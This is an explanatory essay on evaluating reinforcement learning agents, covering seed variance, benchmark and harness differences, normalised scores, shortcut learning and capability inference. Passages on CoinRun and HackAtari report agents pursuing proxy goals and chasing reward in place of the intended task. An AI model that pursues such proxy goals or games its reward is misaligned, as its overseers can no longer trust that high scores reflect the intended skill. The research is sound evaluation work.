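When researchers evaluate an algorithm, each data point is a whole training run, so they usually have few of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed how misleading a few runs can be. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents with the same algorithm and settings, varying only the random seed, and split them into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms.

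Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, urged researchers to report intervals along with their averages. They recommended calculating them with the bootstrap, which in its simplest form works as follows:

1. From the final scores of R agents, draw R scores at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Average the scores drawn.
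3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The interval is the range that remains.

The bootstrap is unreliable with few runs, even though it does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. With three agents, one draw in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest score three times. The method cuts off only 2.5% of draws at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores fall symmetrically around the true average, all three land on the same side of it 25% of the time, and the supposed 95% interval then does not contain the true average.

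Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how quickly the uncertainty shrinks in practice. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in which simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as walking or reaching goals, and incur a cost for violations such as touching a hazard. An algorithm counts as safe on a task if its average cost per episode stays below 25. The simulator runs on a graphics processor and is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could train 1,280 agents, using eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each.

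Across tasks and algorithms, the distance from the average to either end of its 95% interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was only about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three other tasks. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some agents never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three agents happened to have similar scores. A researcher who stopped at three seeds could not have told from the interval that it was too narrow.

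Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the difference between the algorithms. If interval half-widths are 22% of the mean, two algorithms that average 100 and 120 have intervals of 78 to 122 and about 94 to 146, so five seeds could not show which is better. Except in very small samples, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many seeds.

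### Rankings at three levels of difficulty

Each CRAX task comes in three levels, which differ mainly in one parameter. A humanoid must move forward with its centre of mass below 1.30, 1.15 or 1.00 metres. A six-legged robot must keep two, three or four of its feet off the ground. In a task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, the goal stands still at Level 1 and moves at the higher levels, twice as fast at Level 3 as at Level 2.

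Tomilin and colleagues credit an algorithm with a win on a task if it earned the highest reward of all the algorithms that stayed safe. Four of the eight algorithms had these results:

| Algorithm | How it limits cost | Wins at Levels 1, 2, 3 | Tasks on which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Learns how heavily to penalise cost | 2, 0, 0 | 88%, 100%, 100% |
| P3O | Raises its penalty when cost exceeds the limit | 2, 3, 3 | 62%, 75%, 75% |
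| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 1, 2, 3 | 75%, 88%, 88% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 1, 2, 0 | 75%, 62%, 38% |

PPOLag ties for first in number of wins at Level 1 and for last at Levels 2 and 3, while FOCOPS rises to a tie for first. But PPOLag was the only algorithm that stayed safe on every task at Levels 2 and 3, so a user who cares mainly about safety would rank it first there.

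The wins are weak evidence for any ranking. If all eight algorithms were equally likely to win each task, at least one would win two or more of the eight tasks at a given level 99.8% of the time. P3O won eight of the 24 contests across all levels. If the contests were independent and decided by chance, an algorithm picked in advance would have only a 0.7% chance of doing that well. But nobody picked P3O in advance, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the eight algorithms would do that well, which is about 5%.

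Some of the margins were tiny. On one Level 1 task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 and PPOLag only 34.3, but PPOLag won because FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was just over the limit. PPOLag won its other task by about 1%. At Level 3, P3O won the six-legged robot task with a reward of 0.1, while the other safe algorithms got 0.0.

The rewards themselves are more informative. At Level 1, FOCOPS earned 64.3 for pushing the block, and PPOLag earned 26.6. With the six-legged robot, FOCOPS earned only 0.4, and PPOLag earned 15.5. The levels also affected the algorithms differently. In a task where a robot travels between goals, PPOLag's reward fell from 34.3 at Level 1 to 16.7 at Level 2, while FOCOPS's rose from 37.2 to 73.3.

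An algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. PPOLag has a setting that limits how much one update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPOLag's reward for pushing the block rose from 25.3 to 81.2, above the 50.3 that FOCOPS earned with its standard settings. They used only three seeds for this comparison, on one of the two tasks where three seeds had given a falsely narrow interval. However, two related algorithms improved by similar amounts, so luck is unlikely to explain the gains. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges.

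### Two robots called Hopper

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Researchers commonly use two versions, one from the software package OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, which both run on the same physics simulator. In the Gym version, the robot earns a bonus for staying upright, and the episode ends when it falls. In the DeepMind version, the robot has an extra joint, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls at the start.

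Voelcker and colleagues trained agents on both versions with 30 seeds per algorithm. They compared soft actor-critic with MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that also learn a model of the environment. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or outperformed soft actor-critic. On the DeepMind version, soft actor-critic struggled, but MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

The rule that ends an episode after a fall explains only part of the difference. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version, MBPO did worse, but the other two algorithms scored about as well as before. Learning a model is not the cause, since TD-MPC2, a newer algorithm that also learns one, performs well on the DeepMind version.

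The rule did matter for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which receives no reward and learns behaviours that it can tell apart. In the original experiments on the Gym version, it learned a variety of movements. On the DeepMind version, it learned to settle into different motionless poses, which are easy to tell apart. A researcher who had tested DIAYN only on the DeepMind version would probably not have described it as a way to learn skills.

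Voelcker and colleagues accept that different results may be unsurprising, since the two versions can be seen as different tasks. They object that researchers often choose a benchmark because it has "legged robots", as if any such benchmark would do. The original papers on all four algorithms used the Gym version, so the developers may have tuned the algorithms to it. A study of one robot cannot show how common such reversals are, but it does show that more seeds would not have prevented this one. Running 30 seeds on the Gym version alone would have given a precise average for that version and no information about the results on the other.

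Two versions of a task can also produce similar final scores. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run below a speed limit in both CRAX and an older benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. They used the same algorithm and speed limit in each, with ten seeds. In both, the agents reached a reward of about 3,000 and a cost of about 25, but this took about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. A claim about learning speed would therefore have depended on the choice of benchmark.

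### One model in two test setups

An agent built on a language model depends on software, often called a harness, that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. A different harness can change the score even when the model and the tasks stay the same.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it used a provider adapter, a setup adapted to one company's models. ARC Prize also has a standard setup that is the same for every company's models.

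The two setups differ in what they keep from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how similar changes affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to interpret the game again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

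ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for another model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by about three points with the adapter and by 45 points on the standard setup, where the model does twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. An experiment on the value of reasoning would therefore support different conclusions in the two setups. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%, the best of the six results with the adapter. The maximum-effort run scored slightly lower, so some of the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% is probably luck.

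GPT-6 Astra is much better at these games than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, both on the standard setup and with the harness. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With a harness similar to Astra's, Sol reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that its own products use. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Each position makes sense for a different purpose. A customer who will use the model with its memory features needs the score with the adapter. The standard setup compares models under identical conditions, but it may disadvantage models trained to work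 with their earlier reasoning available, as OpenAI's are. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

### Scores relative to people

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 does not correspond to the performance of an average person, because the human baseline for each level excludes people who did not complete it. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with this baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If ten people try a level, four finish in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, and six give up, the baseline is 35 actions, the median of the four who finished.

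OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was about four fifths of an average person's score. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

For Atari games, whose points have no common scale, researchers usually calculate a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

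A normalised score of 0 means that the agent plays no better than chance, and 1, or 100%, means that it matches the human. The score depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. If a random player scores 100 points, a beginner 300 and the agent 1,100, the agent's normalised score is 500% relative to the beginner, but only 100% relative to an expert who also scores 1,100.

A normalised score can become very large when the human barely beats the random player, because the score is divided by the gap between them. Suppose an agent scores as follows in eight games: 2%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%, 120%, 150% and 4,000%. Its mean is 553%, although it scores below the human in five of the eight games. Its median is 60%, and would still be 60% if the agent scored 0% in its three worst games.

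Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the eight games, it is the mean of 20%, 50%, 70% and 120%, or 65%. A single extreme score cannot dominate the interquartile mean the way it dominates the ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also tends to vary less than the median when researchers repeat an experiment, because it uses half of the scores, while the median uses only one or two.

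The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms across many tasks and seeds, but it is a poor measure of one agent's reliability. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its episodes and fails in the rest, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, its interquartile mean is 100%, because the calculation discards the lowest quarter of scores, which contains every failure.

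## Does success on the training task show that the skill was learned?

An agent can earn a high average score without learning the skill its designers intended. Suppose a delivery robot trains only in buildings where every doorway has a yellow frame. It may learn to look for doorways or to look for yellow, and its success rate in those buildings will be the same either way. Looking for yellow is a shortcut, meaning a cue or habit that earns reward in training without the intended skill. An evaluator can find out which cue the robot relies on by repainting the frames.

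### Changing one condition

Repainting the frames is an example of controlled variation, which has four steps:

1. Train the agent under one set of conditions.
2. Freeze its policy, so that it learns nothing more.
3. Change one condition and leave the others alone.
4. Run the agent under the old and new conditions, and compare the results.

Without the second step, the agent could acquire the missing skill during the test. Researchers call a test without further training "zero-shot", and they call the loss of performance the zero-shot generalisation gap. With J(π, c) as the expected return of policy π in context c, it is

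gap = average of J(π, c) over training contexts − average of J(π, c) over unseen contexts

The usual protocol tests the agent in two sets of unseen contexts, one inside the training range and one outside it. For a robot trained with various loads between 2 and 10 kilograms, a new load of 5.3 kilograms tests interpolation and one of 15 kilograms tests extrapolation. If the robot succeeds in 90% of episodes with its training loads, 86% with new loads inside the range and 40% with heavier ones, the gaps from its training performance are 4 and 50 percentage points. The average over all three sets, 72%, would not show that most of the drop occurs with heavier loads.

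Benad, Banerjee and colleagues followed this protocol on simulated control tasks in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026). They drew 20 contexts for each of the three sets, trained ten agents per method, each with a different seed, and ran every agent for ten episodes in each context. One method was domain randomisation, which trains a single policy in many contexts without giving it the current context as input. Their own method infers the context from the effects of the agent's recent actions.

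Domain randomisation scored 0.52 over the three sets and the proposed method scored 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was small (0.71 against 0.76) in tasks where only quantities such as gravity or friction varied, but large (0.41 against 0.80) where two contexts could require opposite actions, for example because the motors ran in reverse.

As in Biedenkapp's toy problem, a policy without memory cannot tell which context it is in, so it does badly even in the contexts it trained on. The 0.41 is therefore not mainly a generalisation gap. The published figures fit this explanation. The new method led domain randomisation by about 52% over all three sets and 58% on unseen contexts, so much of its lead must already have existed in training. An agent that fails equally often everywhere has a generalisation gap of zero, so a gap is hard to interpret without the scores used to calculate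 it.

A single change to the task can also alter a great deal of what the agent observes. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, distinguish the rules of an environment, such as what each action does, from their physical setting, such as the layout. They trained two kinds of agent in one room of a four-room grid world. Both kinds learn a model that predicts the effects of actions, and Mesbah and Wu measured how much worse its predictions were in the other rooms, where the same rules applied:

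G = log₁₀( prediction error in the new room / prediction error in the training room )

A G of 1 means that the error is ten times as large. When the agents observed their coordinates and direction, the error grew in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates were far outside the training range. When they observed only their distance from nearby obstacles, the error stayed much more stable. A step forward works the same way in every room, but in a new room, an agent that observes coordinates receives numbers it has never encountered. These were prediction errors, and Mesbah and Wu did not measure how often the agents then failed at a task. Even so, part of a generalisation gap may come from how the task is represented in the agent's observations.

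### The coin at the end of the level

Game researchers often generate their contexts procedurally, using a program that creates levels from rules and a few settings. Cobbe and colleagues published the best-known collection of such games, Procgen, in 2020. According to *DiscoGen*, procedural generation helps agents cope with a whole distribution of levels instead of fitting the levels they have seen. The standard test is to train an agent on the first 200 levels of a game and evaluate it on an unlimited supply of later ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also uses this test.

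Testing an agent on unseen levels can reveal that it memorised its 200 training levels, but not that it learned a shortcut that works on every level the generator produces. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the far end of the level. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere and found that agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, as Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues recount in *HackAtari* (2024). On ordinary unseen levels, such an agent collects the coin every time it reaches the end, so its generalisation gap can be small.

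This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable under new conditions but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from capability misgeneralisation, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a failure to carry out a goal competently. The evaluator has to look at the traces to distinguish the two, because an agent that falls into a pit and an agent that runs past the coin both lower the success rate by failing to collect it.

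*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* points out that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without additional structure or prior information. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explain every training reward equally well, so nothing in the agent's experience favours the goal the designers intended. The agent's failure is therefore due as much to the training levels as to the agent itself.

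Engineers who know a system's equations can supply some of the missing structure. The method in that work uses the equations to calculate how each recorded step would have turned out if, for example, friction had been slightly different. The bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the distance from the training context, so the method is much more dependable for nearby contexts.

When a shortcut fails on only a few training levels, the training objective can affect whether the agent ends up relying on it. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99% of levels and somewhere else in 1%. An agent that always runs to the end collects 99% of the coins, and an algorithm that only requires a near-optimal average return may stop there. The agent's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus its own. With a reward of 1 for the coin, this agent has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and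 1 on the rare ones, so an algorithm that minimises the largest regret cannot stop at this agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this result. Goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments on generated grid worlds, domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the minimax regret policy. Minimising regret would not help if every available level had the coin at the end, because an agent that always ran to the end would have no regret on any of them.

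### Easier versions of Atari games

Most robustness tests make a task harder, which would make people do worse too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues instead tested agents mostly on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting parts of its memory while it runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells store the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns the cars black.

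Other edits change how a game plays. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. HackAtari creates a "lazy enemy" by checking at every step which way the ball is moving. While the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari keeps writing the opponent's previous position back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues tested six standard algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel, on 17 games and 32 variations of them. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and each played 30 episodes of each version. For comparison, 128 people played 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, then played its variation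 for 15 minutes. (The paper also gives totals of 30 variations and 134 people, but its full list has 32 variations and its analysis covers 128 people.)

To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues calculated the relative change in performance after subtracting the score of a random player:

change = ( (M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old) ) / | M_old − R_old |

M is the agent's score and R is a random player's score in the same version of the game, new or old. If a random player scores −20 in both versions of Pong and the agent's score drops from 18 to −15, M − R falls from 38 to 5, a change of (5 − 38)/38, or −87%.

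People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and by a large margin on 11 of those. All six algorithms performed far worse on most of the variations. IMPALA did best, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. (Its raw scores fell by that much on only nine, so the tenth apparently depends on the correction for random play.) IMPALA's average across all the variations still stayed above the level of expert human players, so the average again did not reflect failures in particular games.

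The raw scores show how unevenly the changes affected the agents:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all the blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
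| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong: the opponent is "lazy" | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: the shields are three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

### Following the wrong paddle

The result in Pong is the clearest example of a shortcut. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can tell the ball's height from the paddle's and return the ball by watching the opponent. When the opponent stood still, which should have made it easier to beat, five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a score of −15 means the agent lost 6–21.

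Delfosse and colleagues (2024) describe earlier experiments that hid the opponent altogether, in which the agents again failed to catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agent was following the ball. The maps show which objects influence a decision but not how the network uses them.

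IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, so agents trained on Pong do not always learn the shortcut. IMPALA had the second-lowest score of the six algorithms on the original game, so choosing an agent by its training score would have ruled out the only one that could cope with a lazy opponent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's parallel data collection and smoother policy updates make it more robust, but they leave testing this to future work.

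### Does failure on an easier version mean that the skill is missing?

Delfosse and colleagues conclude from such results that the agents rely on shortcuts and have not learned to choose actions for the right reasons. They argue that an agent with the intended skill would do at least as well on an easier version of the task, so an agent that does worse cannot have the skill. This argument is valid only if the agent can still recognise what is on the screen and the skill still earns points.

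In Boxing, the agents probably failed because they could not recognise their own boxer, which they had never seen in red. A network that had learned exactly when to punch, but could no longer locate its boxer, would have failed just as badly as one that had never learned to box. In Breakout, unfamiliar colours were not harmful in themselves, since DQN and PPO did slightly better when all the blocks turned red. They failed when the ball and paddle changed colour, which suggests that they identify those two objects partly by colour. That is a serious weakness, but it does not show whether the agents have learned where to move the paddle once they have found the ball.

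Delfosse and colleagues tested this explanation with agents that receive properties of the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of the raw image. Colour changes barely affected these agents, as one would expect if recognition had been the problem, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. The most robust object-based agents, SCoBots, choose their actions with decision trees. They lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games, and about 20% overall on a scale relative to expert players.

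The results with object-based agents make it unlikely that unfamiliar images explain all the failures. Unfamiliar input could still be a cause, because a list of objects can also contain something new, such as a row of cars with a speed of zero.

In Freeway, the agents' scores depended heavily on the details of the variation. PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 when all the cars stood still, but rose to 39 in another HackAtari version, labelled "stop all cars edge". IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first version and only 11 in the second. Each agent can evidently cross a road on which nothing moves, at least when the cars are in certain places. An evaluator who had tried only one version would have wrongly concluded that one of the agents could not do this.

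The game Kangaroo is a problem for the assumption that the skill still earns points. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but she can also earn points by punching monkeys. The trained agents preferred punching, and removing the monkeys also removed those points. The agents had not learned to reach the joey, but they had learned to do what their reward encouraged, since punching monkeys earned a high score. The mistake was using the game's points to measure whether an agent could rescue the joey.

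An evaluator can check whether a variation is learnable by training another agent on it directly. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO in their 2024 experiments, which used shorter training runs and a smaller human group, with at least three people per game:

| Game and change | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation | People, original → variation |
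|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the variation did about as well on it as agents trained on the original did on the original. The variations were therefore not too hard for PPO and offered enough points, so the losses must come from what the agents trained on the original had learned. In Kangaroo, PPO scored nothing even after training on the version without enemies. That version is easy for people, and the player can still earn points by collecting fruit or reaching the joey, but PPO did not learn to do either within 10 million frames of training.

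The table also shows that, even after its collapse in Pong, the PPO agent played as well as the people did against the lazy opponent, and clearly better than a random player, who scored −20.1. It had lost most of its advantage but could still return the ball to some extent. It is therefore more accurate to say that the agent relied on the opponent's movements than that it never learned to play.

### The comparison with people

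People playing an Atari game for the first time already know that a boxer in a red shirt is still a boxer and that a stationary car will not run them over. Delfosse and colleagues accept this and conclude that designers should build more such prior assumptions into their agents. But then the human results show only that somebody with a lifetime of other experience can handle the variations, not that the original game contains enough information to learn how.

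The comparison also favoured people in other ways. The agents' policies were frozen, while people could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. A control group that played the original game again would have shown how much. The participants were also not professional players, so they had more room to improve than an agent that was scoring 18 out of 21 in Pong. These advantages could inflate the improvement in people's scores, but they cannot explain why an agent's score in Boxing fell from 99 to −1.

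The human results were also a check that the variations were easier, and two of the 15 did not clearly pass. In Ms. Pac-Man, people did notably worse in the new maze, although the smaller human group in 2024 had done better in a new maze. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had settled on a safe route that the new maze did not have. In Bank Heist, the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player but also increased the reward for robbing a bank. People's scores dropped slightly, and all five algorithms tested on it scored zero. The algorithms could equally have failed because the game was harder or because they had learned a shortcut.

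Even the variations that are easier for people have no common scale of difficulty, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the size of a loss hard to interpret. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three reduced it to 475. The larger shift did more damage, but nobody can say whether it is a larger change than a lazy opponent in Pong. A loss of 89% in one game and 87% in the other would therefore not mean that the two agents are equally brittle.

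Delfosse and colleagues also warn that developers may eventually overfit their agents to the HackAtari variations. Other researchers have begun to use these variations as a standard test. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains object-based agents on 13 original Atari games and evaluates them on HackAtari versions. A larger supply of variations would make such overfitting harder. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games in new source code, where researchers can change the rules directly instead of searching for the right memory cell.

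### Harder versions

Failure on a harder version of the task is weak evidence that an agent learned a shortcut. If the ball in Pong moves twice as fast, an agent that tracks it perfectly may still be unable to move its paddle in time, and people would also miss more often. Training a second agent on the fast version can also help here. If it succeeds, the fast version is playable, and the first agent's failure is due to what it did or didn't learn at normal speed.

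Success on a harder version does not rule out a shortcut either. The opponent's paddle would still follow a faster ball, so an agent that watches the opponent might still win. A CoinRun level with more pits and enemies is harder, but an agent that always runs to the end can still collect the coin. To expose a shortcut, the evaluator has to separate the cue from the goal, which may make the task easier, harder or neither.

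Harder versions are still needed to find out how far an agent's competence extends. If a robot will have to carry 15 kilograms, its owner needs to test it with 15 kilograms, not just lighter loads. If the robot drops the load, the owner knows not to use it for the job, whether the cause is a shortcut, a weak motor or a load that no policy could carry.

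## How can abilities be inferred from a pattern of successes and failures?

A single failure can have several causes. Suppose a piece of food rolls behind one of three walls, and an agent has to cross a ramp and go around that wall to reach it. If the agent fails, it may not have seen the food, may have forgotten which wall hides it, or may be unable to cross the ramp. It may also lack object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. Success is ambiguous too, because an agent that has only learned to go forward and turn left will find the food whenever it is behind the left wall.

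Results on other tasks can narrow down the possible causes of a failure. If the agent crosses ramps easily to reach visible food and does well on other memory tasks, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) calls this inference triangulation. An evaluator can do it by eye for three tasks, but needs a statistical model of how abilities produce success for hundreds of tasks that each require several abilities.

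### Item response theory

The best-known model of this kind is item response theory, which gives every agent an ability θ and every task, or item, a difficulty b. In a common version, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. If θ equals b, the probability is 50%. With a at 1, it is 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit and 88% when it exceeds it by two. (METR's time horizon rests on a curve of the same shape, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.)

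Researchers estimate each agent's ability θ and each item's difficulty b from a table of many agents' results on many items, by finding the values that make those results most probable. Only the difference θ − b affects the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers often set the average ability of the tested agents to 0. Suppose three agents have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a much stronger agent joins them at 4. The average is now 1, so the abilities are shifted to −2, −1, 0 and 3, even though the first three agents have not changed. All the difficulties also fall by 1, so the predictions stay the same.

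A change in the mix of agents can reverse which of two items is rated harder. Suppose one item has a tiny reward close to the agent and the other has a large reward far away. Agents that see poorly but move well find the tiny reward harder to reach, while agents that see well but move poorly find the distant one harder. If a model gives each item a single difficulty, the ranking depends on which kind of agent is more common in the sample. Multidimensional item response theory gives each agent several abilities, but it also estimates them from the results of whichever agents took part. Burden and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for AI, because new systems keep replacing old ones.

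Most item response models can't predict success on a new item, because its difficulty is unknown until agents have tried it. The linear logistic test model is an exception, because it calculates an item's difficulty from its features.

### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues also start from task features, but they infer the abilities of one agent from that agent's results alone. They call their model a measurement layout, and an evaluator builds and uses one as follows:

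1. Describe every task by the features that make demands on the agent, such as the distance to a reward.
2. Give the agent an unknown ability for each kind of demand, in the same units as the demand.
3. Add possible biases, such as a preference for turning right, and a noise level for unexplained successes and failures.
4. Write formulas that turn abilities, biases, noise and task features into a probability of success.
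5. Use the agent's results to infer its abilities, biases and noise level.

The simplest layout in their paper is for tasks in which an agent has to find and reach a visible reward. It uses the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability:

navigation = σ( navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ · behind) + bias × side )

vision = σ( visual ability − smallness )

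P(success) = (1 − noise) × navigation × vision + noise × ν

"Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 1 for one behind it. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for the centre and 1 for right. "Smallness" is higher for smaller rewards, and ν is 1 minus the agent's average success rate. The formula multiplies navigation by vision because the agent needs both. If one ability could make up for a lack of another, the evaluator would add them instead.

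Suppose an agent has a navigation ability of 4 and a visual ability of 1, with no bias or noise. A reward with a smallness of 1 lies directly behind it at a distance of 2, which makes the navigation demand 3. The navigation margin, or ability minus demand, is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The vision margin is 0, which gives 0.50. The predicted chance of success is 0.73 × 0.50, or about 0.37. Moving the reward in front of the agent would raise this chance to 0.44, while enlarging the reward to a smallness of 0 instead would raise it to 0.53. Poor vision therefore lowers this agent's chance of success more than the reward's position does.

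Inference works backwards from results to abilities. Suppose there are two possible explanations for an agent's results, weak vision and weak navigation, and they are equally likely at first. The agent fails to reach a small, distant reward. This failure is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The agent then reaches a large, distant reward, which has a probability of 0.8 if its vision is weak and 0.2 if its navigation is weak. The odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of weak vision. If the agent also fails to reach a small, nearby reward, and this failure again has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds rise to 16 to 1.

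A real layout covers a continuous range of profiles instead of two. Burden and colleagues start with broad assumptions about each ability and use a sampling algorithm to draw 2,000 profiles in proportion to how well they fit the agent's results. The average of these profiles is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Sixty-eight competitors

The first test used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in a simulated 3D arena with tasks adapted from research on animals and children. Participants trained their agents, usually by reinforcement learning, without seeing the test tasks. Children aged 6 to 10 did significantly better than the best entries on the full set of tests, which also covers skills such as causal reasoning, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023).

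Burden and colleagues chose 69 of the simpler tasks and inferred a profile for each of 68 competitors, about whose design they knew nothing. They contrast two agents in particular:

| | Juohmaru | sparklemotion |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 36% |
| Navigation ability (0 to 5.3) | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.40 ± 0.38 |
| Visual ability (0 to 1.9) | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
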